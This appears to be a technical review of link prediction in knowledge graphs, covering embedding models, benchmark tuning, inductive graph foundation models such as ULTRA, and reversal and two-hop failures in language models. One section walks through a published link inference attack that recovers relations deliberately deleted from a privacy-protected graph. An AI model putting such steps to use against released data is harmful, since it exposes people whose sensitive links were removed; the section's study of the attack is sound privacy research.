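These verdicts come from Sun and colleagues, except those for RESCAL, which they left out. The RESCAL entries follow from its formula. A relation is symmetric if its matrix equals its own transpose (its mirror image across the diagonal), and the two directions get opposite scores if the matrix equals minus its transpose. Transposing the matrix of parent_of gives one for child_of. For composition, the natural candidate is the product of the two relation matrices, but high scores for both steps do not guarantee a high score for the product. In TransE and RotatE, however,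 an exact fit for both steps guarantees an exact fit for the composed triple.

Despite its "yes" entries, RotatE cannot fit every relation. A rotation takes each head to a single point, so siblings still get the same vector. On the FB15k relations with many tails per head, Sun and colleagues found that ComplEx had the best MRR for finding tails, at 0.661, against 0.611 for RotatE and 0.561 for TransE. RotatE also cannot represent a hierarchy of relations, according to *Regex Queries over Incomplete Knowledge Bases* (2020). Mother_of implies parent_of, but if the two are the same rotation, every parent is a mother. *ExpressivE* (2022) solves this by representing a relation as a region instead of a single target, so the region for mother_of can lie inside the region for parent_of.

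### When one example becomes a law

The exact fit that makes the grandparent inference work can also produce unjustified inferences. In the example graph, Padrexol inhibits KR9, KR9 is involved in Harsen disease, and Padrexol treats the disease. If TransE fits all three triples exactly, its vectors satisfy treats = inhibits + involved_in. Zelorine also inhibits KR9, so Zelorine + treats equals Harsen disease, and the triple gets the highest possible score based on one other drug. A rule learner would have recorded that only one example supported the rule, but the vectors don't store that count.

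Kim and Kim (2026), in *Pattern Over-Generalization of Knowledge Graph Embedding*, call this over-generalization and show that it affects a family of models, including RotatE. They found that many patterns in the benchmarks have little evidence. Of the compositions that occur at least once, 88.6% in WN18RR, 65.3% in FB15k-237 and 52.8% in YAGO3-10 have ten examples or fewer. One of these, in FB15k-237, occurs when a film's writer acted in another film that the graph lists as the first film's prequel. PairRE, a relative of TransE that rescales heads and tails, had learned this coincidental pattern almost as strongly as the sensible pattern that people have the nationality of the country where they were born.

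Kim and Kim then compared the distances that models assign to two sets of conclusions from such weak patterns, those that the graph states and those that it lacks. A ratio of 1 means that the model does not distinguish the two sets. TransE scored 0.927 and RotatE 0.921. The test counts every absent triple as false, though some will be true, so it may slightly exaggerate the problem. PogRE, their own model, has a ratio of 0.869. It gives each relation a full matrix, so in theory a pattern applies to the whole graph only after about as many independent examples as a vector has entries, which is 1,000 in their WN18RR model. As Kim and Kim acknowledge, PogRE may therefore fail to generalize a universal rule that has few examples.

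### What training makes a model learn

A model whose formula can represent a pattern may not learn it, and may answer correctly without using it. Sun and colleagues checked whether trained RotatE models had learned such patterns. For similar_to, a symmetric relation in WN18, the angles clustered at 0° and 180°. The angles for hypernym (a broader term) and hyponym (a narrower term) cancelled out, as they should for inverse relations. In one case from FB15k-237, the angles of two relations added up to those of a third. Training can therefore find these patterns, but a few histograms of the angles do not show how many correct predictions depend on them.

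A better test is to prevent a model from learning the pattern and see how much performance it loses. In *What is Learned in Knowledge Graph Embeddings?*, Douglas, Simkin and colleagues (2021) built an artificial graph of 10,000 entities with 2,499 separate triangles. In each triangle, relation 1 leads from A to B, relation 2 from B to C, and relation 3 from A to C, so relation 3 is the composition of the other two. They hid a fifth of the triples and trained TransE on the rest. A hidden triple is predictable only if the other two sides of its triangle remain. The probability of that is 0.8², so the best achievable MRR is about 0.64.

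TransE reached 0.62. Its vectors also fitted the composition well, with r₁ + r₂ differing from r₃ by only about 2% of the average relation vector's length. Douglas and colleagues then trained a copy of TransE with its relation vectors frozen at their random starting values, so it could not learn that r₁ + r₂ = r₃. The copy still reached 0.58.

This is probably because the three corners of a triangle were linked to nothing else, so a model could find the missing corner by placing linked entities close together. Adding random triples made closeness less informative, and the learned composition then mattered more. With about as many random triples as real ones, TransE scored 0.59 and the frozen copy 0.50. With three times as many, the scores were 0.48 and 0.25.

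Douglas and colleagues found a similar effect on ogbl-wikikg2, a graph of 2.5 million Wikidata entities, where TransE had an MRR of 0.43. Freezing the relation vectors hardly changed this score. Giving every relation the same label, so that "lives in" and "spouse of" became identical, lowered it only to 0.36. These scores were partly due to an easy test, which ranked each answer against 500 random entities. When the question is which language a person speaks, those 500 usually include no other language.

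On a harder test, in which half the wrong candidates were entities that often complete the relation, TransE's score fell to 0.13. Freezing the relations lowered that score by about a third, and removing the labels lowered it by about half. But a simple model that ignored the head entity, and so gave the same answer for every head, also scored 0.13. Only PairRE, at 0.28, clearly beat it. The result did not hold on FB15k-237, where removing the labels lowered TransE's MRR on the harder test by 0.25, so the model relied heavily on the kind of relation there.

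Ali and colleagues instead scored models separately on test triples whose relations follow a given pattern. Nearly all models did well on the symmetric relations of WN18RR, including TransE, which cannot represent them properly. RotatE and TransE did best on composite and antisymmetric relations. These results only partly match the table of patterns. They are also weak evidence about inference, because a triple can have a composite relation even when the graph lacks the path that supports it.

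### How much of the progress was tuning

During the 2010s, almost every new formula came with a higher benchmark score, which its inventors usually credited to the formula. But they often compared a carefully tuned new model with old scores for its rivals. In 2017, Kadlec and colleagues re-tuned DistMult, which by then looked outdated, and got a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 0.798 on FB15k, about the same as RotatE's 0.797 two years later.

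Sun and colleagues, who reported this DistMult score, also retrained two older models, ComplEx and TransE, with their own training method. Most of RotatE's lead on FB15k-237 turned out to come from that method. RotatE had an MRR of 0.338, against a published 0.247 for ComplEx, and the gap had looked like strong evidence that composition matters. After retraining, ComplEx scored 0.319 and TransE 0.332.

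In the largest of these re-evaluations, Ali and colleagues re-implemented 21 models and used 24,804 GPU hours to tune more than 1,000 combinations of formula, loss function and training method on four datasets. TransE, the oldest of the distance-based models in common use, reached a Hits@10 of 57.0% on WN18RR, higher than most published results for newer models. RotatE reached 60.1%, up from a published 57.1%, and a version with only 64 entries per vector reached 58.3%. No loss function was best in every setting, and larger models were not reliably better.

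The choice of formula still matters. TransE did poorly on YAGO3-10, although Ali and colleagues trained models there with only one of their two methods. Hits@10 may also overstate how well TransE performs. In the older published results on WN18RR, TransE was not far behind RotatE on Hits@10 (50.1% against 57.1%), but its MRR was less than half of RotatE's (0.226 against 0.476). A model that puts symmetric partners at nearly the same point would produce this kind of gap, because it would rank the right answer high but seldom first. Some published scores also could not be reproduced. SimplE, another multiplying model, scored almost zero on FB15k once tied candidates no longer counted in its favour.

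Progress since then has been slow. Kim and Kim list the published scores of 21 earlier models. The best MRR on WN18RR, 0.497, dates from 2020, and the best on FB15k-237, 0.365, from 2021. None of the listed models from 2022 to 2025 beats either score. PogRE improves on them slightly, with 0.506 and 0.369. On YAGO3-10 it gets 0.556, below the scores for ComplEx and for AnyBURL with tuned noisy-or in the earlier table of rule learners. Kim and Kim's comparison leaves out both of those scores, and for FB15k-237 it uses the old ComplEx score of 0.247. *Is Architectural Complexity Overrated?* (2025) argues that a light model built from ordinary real numbers can express symmetry, inversion and composition.

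### Recovering links that someone deleted

A program that can infer missing links may also infer links that a graph's owner removed on purpose. A hospital, for example, might delete patients' diagnoses before it publishes the rest of its data. Bouguerra, Harrouche and colleagues, in *Link Inference Attack on Privacy-Preserving Knowledge Graphs*, tested how well such deletion protects a relation, using FB15k-237 as a stand-in for sensitive data. Their attacker sees every triple of the other relations and some triples of the hidden relation, covering about 70% of the entities it applies to. Real attackers might get the hidden relation's triples from an earlier release or an incomplete deletion.

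The more realistic version of the attack, with film genre as the hidden relation, works as follows:

1. The attacker trains TransE on the published graph and picks out the relations whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the vector for genre.
2. These relations help to identify further entities that are probably films or genres. This raises the share of films on the attacker's list from 70.0% to 99.8%.
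3. Any film on the list without a visible genre counts as a target.
4. For every film and genre, the attacker calculates five features: the degree of each, how often each occurs with the hidden relation in the published graph, and how much their sets of neighbours overlap.
5. A classifier (a program that learns to separate two classes) trains on the films with visible genres, then ranks the possible genres of each target.

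The classifier ranked a correct genre first for 74% of 563 target films. For award nominations, it ranked a correct answer first for 46% of 112 targets. It never ranked a correct answer first for a rare relation that links professions to broader professions, but that relation had only three targets. In a simpler version of the attack, the classifier separated true from false film–genre pairs with an average precision of 0.949, against 0.030 for guessing. This result is weaker evidence about deleted links, because the candidates were pairs that some triple in the published graph already joined. They excluded any hidden pair with no other link between its two entities.

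TransE only helps to choose the candidates here, and the five features determine the ranking. Two of them describe the film alone and are the same for every genre, so the ranking depends on the popularity of the genre and the overlap in neighbours. Accordingly, the success rate rose from 43% for films in the least popular genres to 92% for those in the most popular. An attacker who names "drama" for every film will often be right, partly because films usually have several genres and any of them counts as a hit. Bouguerra and colleagues compared their attack with random guessing but not with always naming the most popular genre. That second comparison would show how much the published graph reveals about a particular film.

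## Inferring links in graphs the model has never seen

An embedding model can rank only the entities in its training data. Suppose somebody trains TransE on Mara's family and then adds a second family, in which Runa is Tilo's parent and lives in a town called Ostby. TransE has no vectors for Runa, Tilo or Ostby, and it cannot compute them from the new triples without more training. A new relation causes the same problem.

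Logical rules do not have this limitation. The rule that children live in their parent's town does not mention specific people, so it applies to Tilo as well as to Lena. Path-based graph neural networks also avoid the limitation because they learn weights for relations but no vectors for entities. An entity affects their predictions only through its connections to the query.

### Passing messages from the query entity

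An early example is GraIL, which Teru, Denis and Hamilton published in 2020. To judge a candidate triple, it cuts out the part of the graph between the two entities, labels each entity there by its distance from the two ends, and scores the result with a neural network. It has to repeat this for every candidate, which is slow when there are thousands of towns. NBFNet, from 2021, starts at the known entity and scores all candidates together. For the query (Lena, lives_in, ?) it works as follows:

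1. Lena gets a starting vector that stands for lives_in. Every other entity starts with zeros.
2. Every entity sends its vector along all its links, in both directions. The network multiplies each message by weights that depend on the link's relation, its direction and the relation in the query.
3. Each entity adds up the messages that reach it, and the sum becomes its new vector.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, typically six.
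5. A small network turns each entity's final vector into a score.

In a simplified example, each vector is a single number and there are two rounds. In the first round, parent_of has a weight of 0.9 when followed backwards, from child to parent. In the second, lives_in has a weight of 0.8, and parent_of has a weight of 0.1 in either direction.

| Entity | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
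| Lena | 1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Ivo | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Mara | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Torvel | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |
| The drugs, KR9, Harsen disease | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Torvel's score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, the product of the weights along the path from Lena to her parent to the parent's town. The same weights give Ostby a score of 0.72 for the query (Tilo, lives_in, ?), although neither Tilo nor Ostby appeared in training.

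A real network uses vectors of several dozen numbers and adds the starting vector back in every round, so it can distinguish different routes. Like an embedding model, it trains on stated and corrupted triples. The program has to remove the queried triple from the graph during training, or the network would learn to look for a direct lives_in link between the two entities.

Evidence from several routes can support the same answer. For (Zelorine, treats, ?), the first round of message passing reaches KR9. The second reaches Harsen disease, in which KR9 is involved, and Padrexol, the other drug that inhibits KR9. In the third, Padrexol passes a message to Harsen disease along its treats link. Harsen disease then has evidence from a plausible mechanism and from a similar drug that treats it. The weight each route gets depends on how often such routes led to true links in the training graph.

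Rules and message passing also work well together. *Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion with GNNs and Rules* (2023) describes a hybrid in which AnyBURL's rules pick the candidates and NBFNet re-ranks them. The hybrid beat the best inductive results of the time.

### ULTRA and graphs with new relations

NBFNet still needs weights for parent_of and lives_in, so it cannot read a company's graph whose relations are manages and based_at. ULTRA, which Galkin and colleagues presented in 2024, removes this restriction. From any graph it builds a second one, the relation graph, whose nodes are the relations. Four kinds of link join them, according to how the relations share entities. In the small example graph these are:

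| Link | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| head-to-head | the relations share a head | parent_of and lives_in (Ivo); inhibits and treats (Padrexol) |
| tail-to-tail | they share a tail | treats and involved_in (Harsen disease) |
| tail-to-head | the tail of one is the head of the other | parent_of and lives_in (Ivo); parent_of and itself (Ivo); inhibits and involved_in (KR9) |
| head-to-tail | the reverse of tail-to-head | the same pairs in reverse order |

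ULTRA then passes messages twice, as *Boosting Knowledge Graph Foundation Models via Enhanced Negative Sampling* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes. The first pass runs over the relation graph, where the queried relation starts with a vector of ones and all others with zeros. After several rounds, each relation has a vector that describes its position relative to the queried one. ULTRA uses these vectors as the relation weights for the second pass, which runs over the original graph, starts at the query entity and works like NBFNet. Training only has to learn about 169,000 parameters, covering the four kinds of link, which every graph has, and the rest of the model.

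After pretraining on three graphs (FB15k-237, WN18RR and CoDEx Medium, a sample of Wikidata), ULTRA can infer links in other graphs without further training (zero-shot use). Researchers call such systems knowledge graph foundation models.

This should work because graphs of different subjects can have the same shape. *Graphlets as Building Blocks for Structural Vocabulary in Knowledge Graph Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of family, company and academic graphs. The wife_of links in the family graph have the same structural position as the cofounder_with links in the company graph, so the model could use a pattern it learned from families to infer a missing link in the company graph. But relations with different meanings can also have the same shape. If the "like" and "dislike" links in a graph have identical structure, ULTRA cannot tell the two relations apart.

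### What MOTIF, TRIX, Flock and SEMMA change

MOTIF extends the relation graph from pairs of relations to patterns of three or more. TRIX also records which entity two relations share, and it alternates between updating entities and relations instead of finishing the relations first.

*FLOCK* (Kim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that takes random walks through the graph instead of passing messages. It replaces the names of entities and relations along the walks with labels in order of appearance, such as 1, 2, 3 for entities and α, β for relations. A sequence model reads the walks, and the system combines the results and averages several runs. Because the walks are random, two relations with the same shape usually get different vectors in any one run.

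Kim and colleagues built a test called PETALS to show the difference. In each of its 220 small graphs, swapping two relations leaves the shape unchanged, so a model that sees only the relations' positions has to give both candidate answers the same score. ULTRA, MOTIF and TRIX got 50% right, the same as guessing, and Flock got 100%. The models were tested on the same cases they were trained on, so the result shows only what each model can represent. On 54 ordinary graphs, the zero-shot MRR was 0.366 for ULTRA, 0.390 for TRIX and 0.391 for Flock. Flock was also much slower than TRIX on one sparse version of FB15k-237, taking 147 minutes when TRIX took less than one.

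*SEMMA* extends ULTRA by also using the relations' names. A language model writes a short description of each relation, and the system links relations with similar descriptions in a second relation graph, which it combines with ULTRA's. The average zero-shot MRR on the 54 graphs rose from 0.365 to 0.374. MRR rose most, by 0.33, on Metafam, an artificial graph of family relationships, and fell by 0.09 on YAGO3-10. Names matter most when the queried relation has no triples in the new graph. For a given head, ULTRA then ranks the candidate answers identically for every such relation. On a version of Metafam built this way, ULTRA's MRR was 0.098 and SEMMA's was 0.180.

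### Half of the link is often already there

Scores like these on unfamiliar graphs may not show that relational knowledge carries over from one graph to another. A zero-shot model still receives the new graph's stated triples, so it could score well by using simple regularities in them, such as which towns people usually live in, while gaining little from the pretraining graphs.

Gregucci, Theeb and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Half a Link can Be Enough to Predict a Whole Link*. They split each hidden triple (h, r, t) into a query half, (h, r, ?), and an answer half, (?, r, t). The query half counts as seen if the graph states another tail for h and r, and the answer half counts as seen if the graph states another head for r and t. For example, suppose the hidden triple is (Lena, lives_in, Torvel) and the question is where Lena lives. The query half is unseen because the graph lists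 no other home for Lena, and the answer half is seen because the graph states that Ivo lives in Torvel. If the question is instead who lives in Torvel, with Lena as the hidden answer, the query half is seen and the answer half is unseen.

The table gives the average share of test queries in each case over 57 benchmarks. It also gives the average zero-shot MRR over the 51 benchmarks that have every case and were not used for pretraining. In the "mostly untrained" version of ULTRA, Gregucci and colleagues left all the message-passing weights at random values and trained only the final scoring layer, about a tenth of the parameters. They report two of its overall averages, and the other two, 0.30 and 0.26, are calculated from their scores for each benchmark.

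| Seen in the new graph | Share of queries | ULTRA | ULTRA, mostly untrained | MOTIF | TRIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves | 40.9% | 0.392 | 0.30 | 0.379 | 0.388 |
| Answer half only | 26.5% | 0.547 | 0.419 | 0.529 | 0.561 |
| Query half only | 25.5% | 0.133 | 0.129 | 0.164 | 0.184 |
| Neither half | 7.1% | 0.245 | 0.26 | 0.267 | 0.268 |

All the models do best when only the answer half is seen and worst when only the query half is. The mostly untrained network already shows this difference, so most of it does not come from learning. If other people live in Torvel, messages along lives_in links reach Torvel whatever the weights are, and the scoring layer can use that. Pretraining raises the score from 0.419 to 0.547 when only the answer half is seen, but adds almost nothing when only the query half is. When neither half is seen, the mostly untrained network scores slightly higher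 than the pretrained one.

Answers already in the graph seem to mislead the models. If the graph lists some of Ivo's children, the network gives high scores to them and to entities like them. On WDsinger, a sparse graph drawn from Wikidata, at least one known answer scored as high as the hidden one in 91% of queries with known answers. This is only indirect evidence for the explanation, because filtering removes the known answers, so they can do harm only if wrong candidates resemble them.

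Gregucci and colleagues tested two other explanations for the gap on 17 of the benchmarks. The first was degree, since entities with many links are easier to guess. Among answers with 34 to 55 links, the MRR was still 0.511 when only the answer half was seen and 0.133 when only the query half was seen. The second was that some relations have many tails per head. For those relations, the gap was still 0.431 against 0.061.

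The weak cases include the ones drug researchers care about. Suppose the hidden triple is (Zelorine, treats, Harsen disease) and a researcher asks what treats the disease. The query half is seen because the graph records that Padrexol treats the disease, but the answer half is unseen because the graph records no use for Zelorine. On Hetionet, a biomedical graph, ULTRA's MRR for such queries was 0.016. Its overall MRR was higher, at 0.250, because both halves are seen in 98% of the test queries.

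These shares result from how researchers split the benchmarks, and the average hides differences between models. ULTRA and MOTIF score almost the same overall, at 0.358 and 0.359, but MOTIF is clearly better when the answer half is unseen.

### A baseline that looks one link away

The group behind AnyBURL asked how well one can do on inductive benchmarks with almost no reasoning. Meilicke, Gemulla and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Baseline for Inductive Knowledge Base Completion*, restricted AnyBURL to four kinds of rule, which it learns by counting in the new graph itself. These examples come from one inductive split of FB15k-237:

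- Anyone is an actor (confidence 0.662).
- Anyone who has made a film is a film director (0.333).
- Anyone who has won a particular visual-effects award is a makeup artist (0.263).
- If y is a friend of x, then x is a friend of y (0.666).

The baseline scores candidates by max aggregation. Each of its rules uses at most one stated triple about the query entity, so the baseline cannot follow a path from Lena through Ivo to Torvel.

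The first rule is so strong because of how researchers built the split. In the full FB15k-237, 20.7% of the stated professions are "actor". Cutting the split out of the full graph removed any profession that fell outside it, and 66.2% of the professions that remain are "actor". Ranking professions by frequency alone gives an MRR of 0.432 on the full graph and 0.848 on the split.

Meilicke and colleagues compared the baseline with ULTRA's published zero-shot scores on 27 splits. The baseline's average MRR was 0.429 and ULTRA's was 0.435. The baseline also beat the best models that preceded ULTRA on 23 of the splits. Learning and applying its rules took less than six minutes per split on a laptop.

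Similar average scores do not prove that ULTRA works the same way as the baseline. Meilicke and colleagues suggest that both methods exploit the skewed frequencies, but they did not compare the two query by query. They also note that networks like ULTRA can learn evidence against a candidate (negative patterns), which the baseline's rules cannot express. They therefore conclude only that the published scores are not enough to show that relational knowledge transfers.

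Saying that the baseline does no relational reasoning is also a slight overstatement, because the friendship rule is an ordinary symmetry rule. A supplement from the University of Mannheim appears to give scores for the frequency rule alone. On the WordNet splits these are between 0.007 and 0.063, while the full baseline scores between 0.377 and 0.646. Most of the baseline's success there must therefore come from the other rules, and WordNet has many symmetric relations to which the friendship rule applies.

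The supplement also reports results on seven new inductive benchmarks that Shomer and colleagues designed to remove the distance shortcut. ULTRA had the better Hits@10 on six of them, but its average was only slightly higher, at 0.612 against 0.585.

### Overlap with the pretraining graphs

Another doubt is that 30 of the 54 evaluation datasets share triples with ULTRA's pretraining data, which may raise its score. *SEMMA* reports averages for 22 datasets without such overlap, and does not explain why there are 22 rather than the remaining 24. ULTRA's MRR on these 22 is 0.347, compared with 0.365 on all 54, so the overlap probably does not explain most of the score. This is a rough check, because the 22 datasets may be harder or easier for other reasons.

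Overlap also affects ULTRA differently than it affects a language model. ULTRA has no names or vectors for particular entities, so it cannot memorize the fact that Lena lives in Torvel. Pretraining on the same graph could still tune its weights to that graph's patterns, such as how densely people and places connect. This can improve its results even on a dataset that shares no triples with the pretraining data, if both come from the same source.

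### A standard network on a rewritten graph

Pradel (2026), in *Reification as a Transferable Vocabulary*, asked whether a model needs ULTRA's special design. He rewrote each graph so that every fact becomes a node. The triple (Ivo, lives_in, Torvel) becomes a new node linked to Ivo as its subject, Torvel as its object and a node for lives_in as its type. Every rewritten graph uses the same six kinds of link, which are these three and their reverses. The nodes have no names, so a general-purpose graph neural network can train on one graph and run on any other. The rewritten graph has roughly twenty times as many nodes as the original.

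Pradel trained five standard networks for 30 minutes each on one graph of 4,245 triples, less than a hundredth of ULTRA's pretraining data. The best was a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Its MRR across 40 inductive benchmarks was 0.356. ULTRA scored 0.373 when Pradel ran it, and its published scores average 0.382.

The two models score almost the same, 0.361 and 0.362, on the 13 benchmarks whose source graphs neither was trained on. This is the fairest comparison, but it is small, and nine of the 13 benchmarks come from the same source graph. Pradel also says he decided to report this subset after seeing the results.

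Some of the GAT's deficit comes from one benchmark in which five entities have no triples. No messages reach them, so their vectors never change, and the network happened to rank them first for every query. The GAT's MRR on this benchmark was 0.106, and ULTRA's was 0.473.

Pradel's tests and those of Meilicke and colleagues share two families of benchmarks, which allows a three-way comparison. The table gives average MRR. The baseline's scores come from different evaluation code, so small differences mean little.

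| Method | 12 splits with new entities | 13 splits with new entities and relations |
|---|---|---|
| One-link baseline | 0.561 | 0.329 |
| GAT on the rewritten graph | 0.546 | 0.332 |
| ULTRA, run by Pradel | 0.522 | 0.345 |
| ULTRA, published | 0.549 | 0.352 |

A set of counting rules, a standard network trained for half an hour and a purpose-built foundation model all score about the same. Either they all find the same easy regularities, or the benchmarks are too coarse to distinguish them. Pradel also tried a different training graph, taken from Wikidata. If knowledge about a subject carried over, this should have helped on the Wikidata benchmarks, where the GAT was weak, but the score there fell by 0.003.

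### Evidence that something does transfer

Other results are harder to explain without transfer. Pretraining improves ULTRA's scores wherever the answer half is seen, and only the message-passing weights changed. Kim and colleagues found that Flock's average MRR on 41 inductive datasets kept rising as they pretrained it on more graphs, whereas ULTRA's developers saw little improvement beyond three graphs.

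Gregucci and colleagues also trained ULTRA further on a separate training graph for each benchmark, then tested it on the benchmark's usual test graph. On the benchmarks with new relations, its MRR rose from 0.214 to 0.250 when neither half was seen, and from 0.103 to 0.149 when only the query half was seen. The test graph was the same as before, so the improvement must come from the change in ULTRA's weights. But TRIX got worse in both cases, falling from 0.235 to 0.189 and from 0.166 to 0.115.

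The most striking change was on Metafam, where further training on one set of families raised ULTRA's MRR on other families from 0.344 to 0.999. Near-perfect prediction is possible because family relations largely determine one another. ULTRA can evidently learn such patterns and apply them to people it has never seen, but it learned them from a graph of the same kind, not from its general pretraining on Freebase, WordNet and Wikidata.

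Pradel's last experiment tests transfer to data that differs more from the training graphs. He applied a network pretrained on three knowledge graphs to a database of Formula 1 results, without giving it any names or values, and asked which driver or team a row refers to. On four such columns, the network ranked the correct answer in its top ten for 78% to 100% of queries. The same network with random weights never ranked it in the top ten, and ranking by degree did much worse than the pretrained network. On columns that refer to races, which are nearly identical to each other in structure, the pretrained network was close to random.

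This is stronger evidence of transfer than any of the benchmark averages because it includes a comparison with random weights, though Pradel tried only two databases and calls the experiment preliminary. The networks he had trained on a single graph, including the GAT that came close to ULTRA on the standard benchmarks, never placed the right driver or team in the top ten. On the Formula 1 data, broader pretraining therefore made a large difference that had not appeared on the usual benchmarks.

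## Combining facts stored in a language model's weights

ULTRA and similar models receive a new graph's triples before making predictions about it, whereas a language model often receives none. Its training text may have contained sentences such as "Mara is the parent of Ivo" and "Ivo is the parent of Lena", and training adjusted its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicted such text well. The weights contain no list of triples to look up. If the model names Lena as Mara's grandchild, it may have combined the two facts, or its training text may have contained the answer.

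When the facts are about real people, it is hard to rule out that the model saw the answer in its training text. Many researchers therefore invent the facts, so that no earlier text can contain the answers.

### The reversal curse

The simplest unstated relationship to infer is the reverse of a stated one. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues reported that language models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often failed when a question gave B and asked for A, a failure they called the reversal curse. A program that stored triples would not have this problem, because it could use (Mara, parent_of, Ivo) to answer both (Mara, parent_of, ?) and (?, parent_of, Ivo).

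*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) describes the likely cause. Most language models are autoregressive, which means that they produce text from left to right, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They give a text x₁x₂x₃… the probability

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Training raises the probability of each token given the tokens before it. The sentence "Mara is the parent of Ivo" therefore trains the model to produce "Ivo" after "Mara", but not "Mara" after "Ivo".

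There is another possible cause. The model may simply not have learned that "parent of" and "child of" are inverses.

### Invented families as training text

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, designed an experiment to separate the two causes. Their program generates small graphs of invented people and turns them into text. The relations include inverse pairs such as father and son, symmetric relations such as friend, and each person's job. The program makes three sets of graphs that have no people in common:

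- Training graphs state every relationship in both directions, as in "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A". Zhu and colleagues varied the number of these graphs, N, up to 200,000.
- Evaluation graphs, of which there are always 500, state each relationship in one direction only. Their text is also part of the training data.
- The third set supplies prompts about people who appear nowhere in the training data.

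The program writes each triple as a sentence, using one of four wordings, and shuffles the sentences to produce up to K different paragraphs per graph. Zhu and colleagues trained small models, usually with 12 layers, from scratch on this text. They then trained the models further on questions and answers about the training graphs so that the models could answer questions.

There were three kinds of test. The first asked for facts stated in the evaluation text. The second asked for facts the text only implies, such as "Who is the son of A?" when the text says that A is the father of B. The third gave a fact about two new people in the prompt and asked the model to complete its inverse, as in "C is the father of D. D is the son of", or to answer the equivalent question.

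With 2,000 training graphs, the models answered more than 95% of the questions about implied facts for people in the training text, but almost none of the questions about new people. Accuracy at completing sentences about new people jumped once there were more than 2,000 training graphs, and at 10,000 it was 95% for inverse relations and 97% for symmetric ones. Accuracy on questions about new people jumped once there were more than 20,000 graphs and rose to about 85%. But accuracy on implied facts about people in the training text fell below 5% at 200,000 graphs.

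Zhu and colleagues think the fall is due to limited capacity. A larger training set contains many more names, and a model of fixed size cannot remember them all. Accuracy on stated facts also fell towards zero once N passed 100,000, and a model that cannot recall "A is the father of B" cannot use it to infer the inverse. Models with more layers did substantially better on implied facts at large N, which supports this explanation.

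Varied wording mattered as much as the number of families. At N = 10,000, accuracy at completing inverse relations for new people was 13.5% with one paragraph per family, 66.6% with five and 95.0% with ten. A GPT-2 model that already had ordinary pretraining showed a similar jump, from 6% before it saw any of the invented families to 37.5% after 30,000 and 98.9% after 50,000.

Models could have produced both main results by taking shortcuts. The program chooses the people in each triple independently, so most names probably have only one partner. A model could then answer "Who is the son of A?" with whichever name follows A in its training text, without knowing what "son" means. This would also explain why models with few training graphs did well on implied facts and failed on new people. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that each prompt in the test on new people contains so few names that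 a model may be able to answer by matching them up.

They also tried a rule that needs two facts. If A is the father of B and B is the father of C, then A is the grandfather of C. Accuracy for new people was near zero at N = 50,000 and 47.6% at N = 100,000, which they see as the start of the same kind of jump. However, each prompt names three people, so a model that completed "A is the grandfather of" with one of the other two names at random would be right half the time.

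### Word order or missing logic

For evaluation text such as "A is the father of B", Zhu and colleagues compared questions that keep the order of the names with questions that reverse it.

| Question | Answer | Does the text state this relation? | Order of the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the son of A? | B | No, only its inverse | Same as in the text |
| Who is the father of B? | A | Yes | Reversed |

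The models did much better on questions like the first, although the second only asks for a stated fact. The same gap between the two orders appeared for symmetric relations, which have no separate inverse for the model to learn. For jobs, the training text used both orders ("chef is the job of A" and "A's job is chef"), and the gap almost disappeared.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a diffusion language model, which does not have to work from left to right. On stated facts about people, its accuracy was about four points higher for reversed questions. These results suggest that word order is the main cause of the reversal curse. The single-partner shortcut is consistent with this conclusion, because it also works only in the order of the text. However, the evidence comes from small models, and Zhu and colleagues did not test reversed questions on the pretrained GPT-2.

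A model trained on a fact in both orders may still not learn it as a single fact that it can use in either direction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that hide words anywhere in a sentence and make the model fill them in. On four sets of reversal questions, these methods helped only if training made the model predict the entity that the reversed question asks for. The models' internal vectors also suggested that the two directions were stored as separate entries. A model that passes a reversal test may therefore have learned two facts, just as a graph can contain both (A, father_of, B) and (B, son_of, A).

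### Why knowing both facts is not enough

Answering a two-hop question, such as "In which town does Lena's parent live?", requires two facts. The entity that connects them, here Lena's parent Ivo, is the bridge entity. Researchers call it latent reasoning when a model answers such a question immediately, without writing "Ivo" first.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes tests in which researchers trained existing models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without writing out the steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, a model might learn that an invented person's favourite composer is Mozart and already know that Mozart was born in Salzburg.

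Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked for the cause inside a small transformer. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes a vector for each token through a series of layers. Theirs had eight layers and learned random triples of symbols, so it could not guess an answer from a name's meaning.

The training data contained every triple on its own, but it included two-hop questions about only some of them. I will call the triples in those questions practised.

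 The table shows the results for new two-hop questions.

| First fact | Second fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| practised | practised | perfect after long training |
| not practised | practised | improved later in training |
| practised | not practised | near chance |
| not practised | not practised | near chance |

Only the second fact mattered. Zhang and colleagues explain this by the order of the layers. By the fifth layer, the model has identified the bridge entity, Ivo, so the remaining layers have to use an internal vector for Ivo to look up where he lives. But when the model learned (Ivo, lives_in, Torvel) as a standalone fact, the lower layers found Torvel and the upper layers only converted that result into output. The upper layers never learned to look up the fact unless it also occurred as the second step of a training question.

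Two experiments support this account. In the first, Zhang and colleagues replaced the vector for the bridge entity with one the model had produced for the same entity in a different fact. As training went on, the model answered correctly after more of these swaps, and its accuracy on two-hop questions rose at the same time. The lower layers had therefore learned a consistent vector for each entity. In the second, they used a linear formula to predict the last layer's vector from the fifth layer's. The predictions were almost perfect for single facts but much less accurate for two-hop questions, where the upper layers still have to retrieve a fact.

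The account also suggests a fix, which Zhang and colleagues tested by building a looped version of the model that runs its input through the same four layers twice. Layers that learned a fact in the first pass can then look it up in the second. This version did well on all four kinds of question.

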